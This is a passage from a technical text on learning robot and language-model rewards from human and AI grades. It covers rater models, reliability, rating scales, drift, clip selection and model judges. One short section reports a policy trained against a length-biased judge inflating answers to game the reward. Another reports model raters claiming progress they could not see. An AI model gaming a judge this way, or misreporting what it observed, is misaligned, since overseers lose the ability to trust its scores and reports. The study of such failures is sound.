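Each kind of feedback needs its own version of P(grade | r). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive these from a single assumption: all feedback is a choice among options, and people are more likely to choose options with a higher return. If C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, then

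P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C.

Here r(ψ(c)) is the trajectory's return under r, and β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best. With two trajectories and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
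|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The preferred trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The one they showed |
| Physical correction | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent by the push |
| Switching the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did; −1: what the person expected |

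A physical correction needs the most interpretation. Suppose a passer-by pushes the delivery robot half a metre away from a pram. The push moves one point on the robot's planned path ξ, and the algorithm spreads the change smoothly over the neighbouring points while keeping the two ends fixed:

ψ(Δq) = ξ + A⁻¹Δq,

where Δq is the push and the matrix A links points that are close together in time. Rewards that favour this bent path over the results of other pushes become more probable. A simpler method treats the push as a comparison in which the bent path beats the original. Either way, a push shows in which direction the trip should have been different, which "bad" does not.

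In this scheme, "bad" means the person expected something better. If they expected a trip like B, and each trip lasts ten steps, A's return is 0.9 higher than B's under the brisk reward and 0.78 lower under the balanced one. With β = 3, the probability of "bad" is 0.06 under the brisk reward and 0.91 under the balanced one. The probability of the brisk reward again falls to about 0.22. Jeon and colleagues cover only praise and punishment. For a scale with more levels, an engineer can use a rating formula, such as the ordered logit, to calculate the probabilities for Bayes' rule.

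The set of options is often a guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward. For example, if the joystick used to steer the delivery robot had only one speed, the brisk demonstrations are not evidence of how fast people want it to go. The kind of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who switched the robot off when they could have nudged it probably thought that no small change would be enough.

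### Ways of combining demonstrations with later feedback

If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, each with its own β. An exact update is usually possible only for small problems. For larger ones, engineers approximate the update or look for the single most probable reward.

DemPref, which the Stanford AI Lab described in a 2019 post, uses demonstrations to form a prior over the reward, then refines it by asking the person which of two trajectories is better. It combines the two sources because demonstrations contain a lot of information but are inaccurate, while choices are accurate but each conveys little. In a refined version, the first question includes the demonstration as a third option. The person ranks all three trajectories, and the best one replaces the demonstration in the next question,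 so every question includes at least one reasonable attempt.

Fifteen people used DemPref and inverse reinforcement learning to teach a robot arm to reach a pad without hitting an obstacle. The researchers then tested the results in a slightly different layout. After learning from one user's demonstrations alone, the arm avoided the obstacle so strongly that it never tried to reach the pad. Participants overwhelmingly rated the robots trained with DemPref as better, but they did not find the method easier to use, largely because the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

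Another approach is to let the algorithm request whichever kind of feedback it expects to be most informative. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, the algorithm requested demonstrations first and comparisons later, the same order as in DemPref. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that the best order depends on the person. When a simulated person made many mistakes, comparisons were more informative from the start, even though β was the same for both kinds of feedback. An erratic demonstrator can choose from a great many trajectories, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas the algorithm can select two trajectories to compare that help distinguish between candidate rewards. It may therefore be better to start with comparisons when a robot is hard to steer.

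### Six kinds of feedback compared

Researchers can also train a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and average the models' predictions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between two such groups. A program generated 10,000 examples of each kind.

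No single kind of feedback worked best in every environment. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did well, while demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. In three environments, some kinds produced agents as good as the experts that had trained on the true reward, but in others, such as the swimmer and the four-legged Ant, agents trained on any of the learned rewards did much worse than the experts. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions. This favours descriptions, though it is unclear how an engineer would collect them from people, since the program formed the groups with a clustering algorithm.

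Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, the average matched the best single kind, but on Walker it did no better than a typical one. A plain average weights every reward model equally, however little it has learned. Metz and colleagues therefore also weighted each model by its certainty, but this did not reliably help. In preliminary tests, selected combinations did better than all six together.

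These experiments show how much information each kind of feedback can carry when a program supplies it in bulk, but not how a few dozen grades from a person would improve a reward learned from that person's demonstrations. The simulated corrections were also unusually good, because the program replaced the agent's behaviour with an expert's and kept only the replacements that earned a higher return.

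### Changing an old grade

People change their minds about grades they have already given. If the person withdraws the "bad" for trip A, the engineer has to remove that grade's effect from the estimate, which is possible only if the system has kept the grade. If the system stores only the latest probability, 0.22, the engineer cannot work out how much each grade contributed to it.

Liu and colleagues' method learns from scores between 0 and 10. It keeps every scored trajectory and lets teachers revise the scores during training. When a teacher scores a new trajectory, the screen shows four earlier ones with their scores. Two have the closest predicted returns and two follow the most similar paths. The teacher can change any of these scores or skip the new trajectory. After each update to the reward model, the algorithm recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience.

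Old mistakes matter in this method because it turns scores into fairly confident preferences. For two attempts whose scores differ by g, the soft label for the better one is

1 − 1 / (2(g + 2)²).

The paper describes labels that approach 0.5 when scores are similar, but the formula never produces a label below 0.875, and even a half-point gap gives 0.92. In a small test with people, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated arm to press a button. The researchers did not test how much the option to revise scores contributed.

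### When the reward lacks the right feature

So far, the correct reward has been among the candidates. Now suppose the person pressed "bad" for trip A because the delivery robot spilled a cup of coffee at a kerb. The reward contains only speed and clearance, so the update lowers the weight on speed as before. The robot becomes slower and keeps further from people, but may spill the next cup at the same kerb.

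Adding a candidate reward that penalizes spilling changes the result. Suppose half of the brisk reward's prior probability goes to a third reward with the same weight on speed but a large penalty for spilling. If "bad" has a probability of 0.7 under this reward too, the third reward's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The expected weight on speed then falls from 0.65 to only 0.62, rather than to 0.51 as it does without the third reward, because the spill explains most of the grade.

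*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers cannot list every relevant feature in advance for most real tasks. A neural network that learns from camera images or joint positions does not need such a list, but it needs far more data to work out what the person was reacting to. If someone guides a cup-carrying robot arm around a laptop, the network could infer that they like the cup upright or like curved movements.

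### Overestimating the person's reliability

The value of β is also an assumption. The table shows how it affects the delivery robot's update when the person rates trip A "bad" because they expected a trip like B.

| Assumed β | P("bad") under the brisk reward | P("bad") under the balanced reward | Brisk reward's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
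| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 0.0005 |

If the person wanted the brisk reward and pressed the wrong button, the mistake does little harm when the engineer has assumed β = 1, because the brisk reward is still the most probable. If the engineer has assumed β = 10, the mistake almost rules that reward out.

Ghosal and colleagues show that this asymmetry is general. If a person never errs, the true reward fits their feedback as well as any other candidate, whatever β the engineer assumes, so a value that is too low only slows learning. If the person chooses an option whose true return is lower than the best by some gap, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × gap), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore recommend choosing a lower β when the right value is uncertain.

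A better solution is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues gave seven people a known reward to pursue in a grid world with slippery controls, then chose the β that best explained their demonstrations and comparisons. Measuring β improved what the algorithm learned from the demonstrations, which were hard to give, but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the algorithm also chose which kind of feedback to request. The study was small and did not include ratings.

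A single number cannot describe every kind of error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases. One simulated person headed for a small nearby reward because it never looked far enough ahead to see a larger one. An algorithm that assumes errors are random concludes from this behaviour that the distant reward cannot be much larger. In some simulations, such mistaken inferences were so harmful that ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior would have worked better. Assuming the right kind of bias often avoided most of the harm, even if its assumed strength was wrong.

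Chan and colleagues used a fixed β of 10 for the model that assumed random error, so overconfidence may account for part of the damage. Ghosal and colleagues instead fitted β to simulated people with biases. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness but not with excessive optimism, and it often still did much worse than a correct model of the bias.

Biases can be useful if the algorithm models them correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed more, because those who cared enough about speed drove off the road to overtake.

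### A person who is still learning

People sometimes have to try things to discover what they want. A customer might grade the delivery robot's fast trips "good" for a week before realising that its close passes bother the neighbours. The early grades all err in the same direction, so averaging more of them does not remove the error. This differs from a change in standards as the robot improves, because here the customer has learned something new about the trips.

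*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how an observer can learn a person's preferences by watching them act. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, it can learn which choice is best. In the simplest case, predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one works almost as well as the person's own learning. But no algorithm is guaranteed to learn how good the other options are. For example, if someone ends up watching only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether they would rather see a comedy or a western.

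An observer can learn more about the rewards if the person keeps making mistakes of a known form. Suppose the person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its estimated reward), and their estimates converge on the truth. The observer can then infer differences in reward from how often the person chooses each option. In the long run, an option chosen twice as often as another has a reward log 2 / β higher.

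These results concern actions, but grades given during learning raise the same difficulty. Bayes' rule, in the form used so far, gives the first day's grade as much weight as the last day's. An engineer could assume a lower β for early grades, or ask the customer to grade a few old trips again. Regrading takes more of the customer's time, but it replaces a mistaken grade instead of only reducing its weight.

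### How the robot's competence changes corrections

People also respond to how good the robot seems. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. They could push the arm whenever they thought it was about to fail. Each person watched 64 attempts by either a weak robot, which would have succeeded in a quarter of them without help, or a competent one, which would have succeeded in three quarters. Participants believed the robot was learning from their corrections, but its movements were planned in advance.

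| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to trust the competent robot too much. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. People also tended to wait longer before stepping in when the robot was weak.

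A rater model therefore needs different probabilities for the two robots. By the rates in the table, a correction is stronger evidence when the robot is weak. It multiplies the odds that the weak robot was about to fail by about 44, compared with 10 for the competent robot. The absence of a correction is stronger evidence when the robot is competent, since it multiplies the odds of success by about 32, compared with about 9 for the weak robot.

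The paper gives the opposite advice about silence. It reports that failures made up 4.1% of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts and 7.1% of the competent robot's. Those figures conflict with the rates above and the number of failures in each condition, which imply about 26% and 1%.

When a reward improves over several rounds, the meaning of the feedback changes. As the robot gets better, people push it more readily for faults they would once have tolerated, and an algorithm that assumes raters never change would take the extra pushes as a sign that the robot had become worse.

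### How far a small error can move the reward

No rater model is exactly right, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove this for people learning or demonstrating a task with continuous actions, such as steering. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed and actual probabilities are the same. For any set of demonstrations and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half of its largest possible value.

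The person in this proof is contrived. Their behaviour departs from the model only in tiny regions around the exact actions in the data. Hong and colleagues show that such extreme cases disappear if the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the weights. Roughly, once increasing a weight has started to make an action less likely, increasing it further does not make the action more likely again. In that case

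average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c measures how strongly concave the function is. Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the squared error. The condition fails in some simple navigation tasks. But in grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with simulated biases and a model of ten real players, the inferred reward consistently improved as the assumed behaviour came closer to the actual behaviour.

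*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aims to characterise exactly which errors each standard model of a demonstrator can tolerate.

Both papers are about demonstrations. Grades come from a short list, so a large difference cannot be confined to a tiny region, but rare grades can have a similar effect. Suppose the rater model assigns a 0.1% probability to a grade of "bad" for trip A under the brisk reward, when the real probability is 1%. A few dozen test grades would probably not reveal the difference. Yet after one "bad", the brisk reward's probability would be 0.6% with the assumed figure and 5% with the real one. A simple safeguard is to assume that some answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did for one answer in ten. At that rate, with three possible grades, each grade has a probability of at least 3.3% under every reward, and no single grade can shift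 the odds between two rewards by a factor of more than 28.

### Feedback that no candidate explains

An algorithm can sometimes detect that its candidates are inadequate by checking whether any of them makes the feedback likely. Suppose the delivery robot spills coffee on a trip with speed 0.6 and clearance 0.6, and the person prefers a trip with 0.5 for both. For every possible w1, the trip with the spill has the higher return, by 1 over ten steps. At β = 3, every candidate therefore gives the person's choice a probability of about 5%. Updating with Bayes' rule does not reveal the problem, because this common factor cancels and leaves the candidates' probabilities unchanged.

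One way to do this is to estimate β for each piece of feedback, along with the weights. Here the best estimate is zero, which means that the person's choice looks random under every candidate. A low β makes the update smaller, so the algorithm discounts feedback it cannot explain. This protects the existing reward, but the robot keeps spilling coffee.

Discounting would not have helped after trip A, because the balanced reward explains that "bad" well, though incorrectly. The error would become apparent only when slow, careful trips also spilled coffee and received bad grades. A low β could also result from a careless rater. If the same kinds of trip always receive the unexplained bad grades, a missing feature is more likely.

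The robot can then ask the person to teach it the feature. In the method of Bobu and colleagues, a robot that detects that its features are incomplete requests "feature traces". To teach an arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop and gradually moves it away, without having to assign a number to any position. The algorithm assumes that the feature is highest at the start of each trace and decreases along the way, so a trace with 20 positions provides 190 ordered pairs. For the delivery robot, a trace might begin with the cup about to spill and end with it level.

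In tests with a seven-jointed arm that already had some of the features, learning the missing one this way gave a reward that generalised better than one from a neural network trained directly on the raw state and the known features. Novices could also teach useful features, although they did so online with a simulated arm because of the pandemic. When the robot had to learn all its features from novices' traces, its advantage over the neural network was less clear. The person also has to know which feature is missing and be able to vary it gradually, which is easier for distance from a laptop than for slowing down near objects.

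## Collecting grades from people

Before anyone can grade the delivery robot, its engineers have to choose a scale, write a question, cut the recordings into clips and decide which clips to show. Each choice affects how much they can learn from the grades about what the grader wants.

### Grading the same clips twice

One way to test a scale is to show people the same behaviour twice. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, recruited 90 crowdworkers to judge a robot arm trying to press a button. Half answered "good" or "bad", and the other half picked a number from 0 to 10. Everyone graded 200 three-second clips, each showing a single movement, and the second hundred repeated the first. The researchers did not mention the repetition, and none of the three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand noticed it.

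| Scale and test | Share of clips on which people agreed with themselves | Agreement from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that people grade about as consistently on the finer scale as on the two-level one if small mismatches are allowed. But a margin of two points either way covers up to five of the eleven numbers, so it is easy to meet. The last column shows how often a person would match their earlier answers if they ignored the clips and picked every level equally often. Real raters don't use the levels equally, so the chance figure is uncertain. For example, someone who calls 80% of clips good at random would agree with themselves 68% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which scale people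 use more consistently, but it shows that a one-point difference between two grades means little, even when both come from the same person.

Sessions took only slightly longer with the finer scale, averaging 29 minutes 22 seconds with two levels and 29 minutes 56 seconds with eleven. The researchers also measured how closely the grades followed the quantities they are assumed to represent in TAMER and COACH, and found no significant difference between the scales.

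### Raters who drift

Repeated clips can also reveal drift, a change over time in how a person uses the scale. The robot did the same things in both halves of the experiment, so any change came from the raters. For 74 of the 90 people, the average grade moved by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-10 scale, or by more than five percentage points on the two-level scale. Of those 74, 48 became more generous. After correction for the number of tests, the two halves differed significantly for 15 of the 45 people who used the two-level scale and 27 of the 45 who used the 0-to-10 scale. Part of the difference between the two groups may be because a finer scale makes small shifts easier to detect.

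Drift in a person's grading does the most harm when the agent's behaviour changes at the same time. If the delivery robot makes its slow trips in the second week, when its owner has become a point more generous, the reward model will learn to reward slowness. Engineers could correct for this by mixing old clips in with the new ones for the owner to grade again, then subtracting the average change in the old clips' grades from the new grades. If two grades of the same clip typically differ by about two points at random, it takes sixteen repeats to measure the shift to within about half a point.

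Yu and colleagues' own remedy is a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It uses each person's grades to work out which numbers that person gives to good behaviour and which to bad. The first 20 grades go into a positive group if they are above the person's average and into a negative group otherwise. Each later grade joins whichever group puts the two further apart, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the grades in one group would have to move to turn it into the other. If a grade lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, the algorithm also swaps the lowest positive grade with the highest negative one to reduce the overlap.

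STEADY then replaces the grade with +c or −c, depending on its group, where

c = 1 ± (share of the group between the two groups' averages) + (share of the group between its own average and the grade).

The sign is plus if the grade is more extreme than its group's average and minus if it falls on the other group's side of that average. Suppose a person's positive grades follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and their negative grades average 3. A 9 becomes +1.84 and a 7 becomes +0.84. Oddly, the formula turns a 6 into +0.98, so a 6 counts for more than a 7 even though it is closer to the negative grades.

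To test the filter, the researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's grades and ran it ten times on the real robot, where the best possible return was 14. On average, agents trained with STEADY earned 4.2 more than those trained on "good" and "bad", 5.1 more than those trained on the raw numbers minus five, and 5.0 more than those for which every number above five counted as good. A filter that compared each grade with the average of the last 20 did worst, 6.1 behind STEADY. The last three comparisons used grades from the same people, so the differences come from how the algorithm processed them. Without STEADY, agents trained on 0-to-10 grades did slightly worse than those trained on two-level grades.

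### How many levels

In the study by White and colleagues that introduced rating-based reinforcement learning, one of the researchers rated a simulated running robot, Cheetah, on scales of two to eight levels. Over three training runs per scale, results were better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. A plausible explanation is that two levels are too few to record the differences a person sees, while eight force them to invent differences between neighbouring levels. The evidence is weak, because one person who knew the method gave all the ratings.

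Kharyal and colleagues asked eight participants to rate clips of two simulated robots, the Reacher arm and the one-legged Hopper. Participants could use as many levels as they liked and add more along the way. They used between 4 and 12, with an average of just over 6. Some put only a single clip in a level. Since R4 always draws one clip from every level, that clip appears in every draw, so misgrading it affects the reward much more than misgrading a clip in a crowded level would.

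A scale may also need more levels early in training, as in Kharyal and colleagues' simulations. If a rater can only grade early attempts as "bad", the agent can't distinguish a promising failure from a hopeless one.

### Wording and clip length

Instructions can influence a person's grades before they have seen any behaviour. Yu and colleagues left negative numbers off their scale because a minus sign would encourage people to divide the grades into good and bad. Their instruction video showed a human pressing the button, so that people would not take a robot's way of pressing it as the standard.

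Kharyal and colleagues gave participants much more guidance. They explained that slow, controlled movements of the arm were better than fast, unstable ones, and that staying near the target was better than reaching it several times, which was better than reaching it once and leaving. Such descriptions help people use the scale in the same way, but they also mean that the grades partly measure how well people applied the researchers' criteria. That is reasonable if the engineer already knows the goal. If the engineer is using the grades to find out how much clearance the delivery robot's neighbours want, the instructions should not suggest an amount.

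Participants in this study could replay a clip. The researchers encouraged them to skip it if they were unsure, which keeps guesses from being recorded as "neutral".

A clip has to be long enough for a person to judge but short enough for the algorithm to work out which steps led to the grade. Kharyal and colleagues used 50 steps for Reacher, the length of a whole attempt. For Hopper they found 50 steps too short to judge and allowed up to 200, but avoided much longer clips because those tend to make reward learning harder. White and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. A person grading such a short clip cannot take into account anything that happens after it, such as a fall caused by a bad landing.

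### Speed and effort

White and colleagues compared rating single clips with choosing between pairs of clips in a study of 20 people who were new to the task. Seven trained Cheetah to run, seven trained a swimming robot, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes on each method, in random order with a break in between. They gave 14.03 ratings per minute, compared with 8.7 choices. For Cheetah, a choice took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

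People in this study rated a clip "good" or "bad" faster than they chose between two clips, but the study did not test finer grades. They watched more clips per minute when choosing, about 17 compared with 14, but each choice required two clips, while each rating required only one. Rating therefore produced more answers per minute.

Agents trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on choices, or better. The averages are hard to interpret because one participant's ratings produced a Cheetah that performed very badly. White and colleagues then compared the three best participants for each method, and the agents trained on ratings performed better, but this is weak evidence because the participants were selected by their results after the experiment. In the questionnaires, people described choosing as more demanding and more discouraging than rating, yet they liked the two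 methods equally. One participant preferred choosing because it was more challenging.

Kharyal and colleagues' participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three people did not receive the survey. They found rating easy, but none of them made choices, so the study did not test whether rating is easier than choosing. The grades were good enough to train on. In Hopper, the average return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with White and colleagues' loss. In Reacher, grades from people worked only slightly less well than simulated ones.

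### Choosing which clips to show

An agent produces far more behaviour than people can grade, and grading much of it would not improve the reward model. White and colleagues' simulated tests used ensemble disagreement to choose which segments of behaviour to grade. The algorithm trains several reward models on the same grades, starting each from different random settings. It then selects the segment whose predicted rewards have the largest standard deviation across the models. When the models agree on a segment, the existing grades probably already determine its reward.

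Information gain also takes into account how reliably the person can answer. It measures how much a grade is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward:

gain = H(grade) − Σ P(r) × H(grade | r), summed over the candidate rewards r.

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible grades, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about which grade the person will give. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the right reward were already known, which comes from the person's inconsistency. The difference between them is the average amount of information the grade provides about the reward.

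Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to the brisk reward (w1 = 0.7) and the balanced one (w1 = 0.46), and the person can answer "bad" or "not bad".

| Trip shown | P("bad") under the brisk reward | P("bad") under the balanced reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.37 bits |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| C, with a blurred video | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.007 bits |

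The robot is most unsure what the person will say about trip B, where the chances are even. But B scores 0.60 under both rewards, so the answer cannot help it choose between them. The two rewards' scores differ by 0.17 for both A and C, so ensemble disagreement would rank those trips as equally useful. Information gain is higher for A because the person can hardly judge C from the blurred video. This calculation depends on the rater model, so an engineer who overestimates the person's reliability will also overestimate how much some questions can reveal.

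Both methods can pick strange behaviour that the agent will never repeat. Kharyal and colleagues instead use stratified sampling, which takes clips from different parts of the quality range. They sort the 50 most recent trajectories by predicted return, then draw a third of their sample from the top 30% and the rest from the remaining 70%. This is close to drawing at random. The preference for promising behaviour comes mainly from the next step, when they cut a segment from each chosen trajectory, half the time at random and half the time where predicted return is highest. The rater is therefore likely to see a bad habit if the reward model has begun to overrate it.

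They also ask for grades more often at the start of training, when the reward model is untrained, and less often later, so that the agent has time to adapt between updates. In two of three simulated tasks, R4 did about as well without either the special sampling or the changing schedule. The same schedule did not improve the competing methods and sometimes made them worse. No single schedule therefore suits every method, but some grades have to be collected late enough to cover the trained agent's behavior.

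White and colleagues suggest changing the kind of question as well. Ratings could first give a rough picture of the whole range, and comparisons could later separate good attempts from slightly better ones. They did not test this combination.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Choosing informative clips is useful only if the person has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded preferences do not reflect real ones. They draw on survey research since the 1960s that found people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. With a constructed preference, by contrast, the person weighs real considerations but forms the judgement while answering, based on whatever comes to mind.

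People rated conversations with language models on a 100-point scale. One person saw the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 and later 54. The first person seems to have had no real opinion of the exchange, which is called a non-attitude, while the second may have seen the answer once as balanced and once as evasive.

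Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because the cases were selected for inconsistency, these proportions don't describe ratings in general. In the source dataset, about one in five pairs of nearly identical items had a gap that large.

Wording also affected people's ratings. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

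Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks. For the delivery robot, they might look like this:

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | Show the same trip again a week later |
| Framing | Ask "How safe was this trip?" and later "How dangerous was this trip?" |
| Order | Show the same two trips in the opposite order |
| Related items | Ask about equally close passes on two different streets |

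The four checks cannot detect a person who consistently answers a different question from the one the engineer meant, such as someone who takes "a good trip" to mean a fast one.

It is less clear what to do with people who fail. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from the harm dataset, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may be removing lenient people rather than careless ones. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves the trained reward model.

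One objection is that ordinary models of rater error already cover this, because the algorithm can treat a 75% preference for one behaviour as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree for constructed preferences, but point out that the same treatment would mistake a non-attitude for a preference and train the reward model to respond to wording. They answer a second objection, the cost of repeating items, by saying that repeating even a small share would help.

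They also accept that people have stable preferences when the difference in quality is clear, as it often is in robot tasks. But clear goals do not guarantee consistent answers. Pressing a button is one of the simplest robot tasks, yet Yu and colleagues' raters switched their answer between "good" and "bad" on almost a quarter of the clips.

### Models as raters

An AI model can grade thousands of clips without fatigue. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts both images and text, as the grader. The model first described what the robot had done and then rated it. In simulated kitchen tasks, "bad" meant the task was incomplete, "good" meant it was complete, and "average" covered partial success and important steps towards the goal, such as bringing the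 object into view.

Adding rating levels did not help this rater much either. Agents did worse with four levels than with two or three. Two levels worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, which clearly either succeeds or fails, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open.

Most ratings were "bad" at first, and some were wrong. Luu and colleagues therefore made sure that every training batch contained clips from all the levels, and replaced White and colleagues' cross-entropy loss with

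L = Σ_i |μ(i) − P(i)| = 2 × (1 − P(the rating given)),

where μ(i) is 1 for the rating given and 0 for the others, and P(i) is the predicted probability of rating i. This loss can never exceed 2. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few false ratings can dominate training. Of their changes, this one helped most. Agents trained with the full method beat those trained with other rewards from vision-language models in six of seven sets of tasks. A real robot arm opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% when its only reward came at the end of each demonstration. Success rates show that the ratings were useful for training, but not how often a person would have given the same ones.

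Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 model raters in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, using 1,117 videos of real robots that annotators had labelled frame by frame. The best models were good at judging whole attempts. They gave their highest score to the most complete attempt at a task in at least three quarters of cases, while a random pick would have found it in fewer than half.

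The models were much worse at detecting when a robot undid some of its progress. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of frames, it detected 36% of these setbacks, and only a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When given the frames in sequence, it detected 24%, but 74% of those it reported were real. Models often detected a dropped object but missed one placed in the wrong spot, which looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. RoboReward, which grades attempts from 1 to 5, was good at selecting successful attempts, but its grade stayed the same through about three quarters of the changes in the task's state. Five levels may be too few to reward each step, even if they are enough to choose between finished attempts.

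A person who cannot see what happened can skip the clip, but none of the models that Liang and colleagues tested could indicate that the view was insufficient. Most of the models that compared pairs of frames still indicated progress when no camera showed the task at all.

Model raters also seem to do better with comparisons than with scores. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu found that language models judged 7 to 10 percentage points more accurately when they compared two attempts than when they scored each one alone, and the gap was wider for the stronger judge. But the judge did little better than chance on near-ties. These are common early in training, when almost every attempt fails in a similar way, so agents that learned a landing task from the judge's comparisons landed far less often than agents that learned from perfect ones.

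Luu and colleagues, by contrast, found that ratings trained better agents than choices did. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Luu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of questions, about 75 per kitchen task. With so few questions, a rating of how good an attempt was can be more useful than a choice between two attempts, even if the choice is more accurate.

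For written answers, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model on medical questions with five judges, all using the same rubrics. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a medical benchmark, up from 0.257 before training, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. Some judges also rewarded length. After training with one of them, 97% of answers reached 4,000 characters, up from 4%. With another judge, a length penalty cut the average answer by more than half without lowering its score.

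Averaging two judges' ratings did not solve the problem, as it scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 that the judges produced separately. Liu and colleagues reached 0.347 when they also ignored answers on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. Their best version, with a different pair of judges, also took into account each judge's confidence. They read the probability that a judge assigned to each rating from 1 to 5, and weighted its average rating by 1 / (1 + variance). A judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a weight of 1, while one that is split evenly between 3 and 5 has the same average but a weight of 1/2. This version reached 0.364, although one of its two judges, GPT-4o-mini, also scored the final answers.

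## Combining grades from several people

Suppose a hundred residents grade the delivery robot instead of one person. Two of them may grade the same trip differently because they use the scale differently, so that one gives an acceptable trip an 8 and the other gives it a 3. They may also want different things, because the robot passes only one resident's front door. An algorithm should correct for differences in scale before it combines the grades. If people want different things, it should find a compromise or learn a separate reward for each person.

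### Strict and lenient raters

Ana and Ben grade the same three trips. Ana gives them 4, 8 and 6, while Ben gives them 1, 3 and 2. The usual correction is to standardise the grades:

z = (grade − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation.

Ana's grades have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.63, and Ben's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Subtracting each person's mean from their grades and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets into −1.22, 1.22 and 0, so the two no longer disagree. *QoNext* (2025) applies this correction to 15,768 ratings of language-model answers before averaging them.

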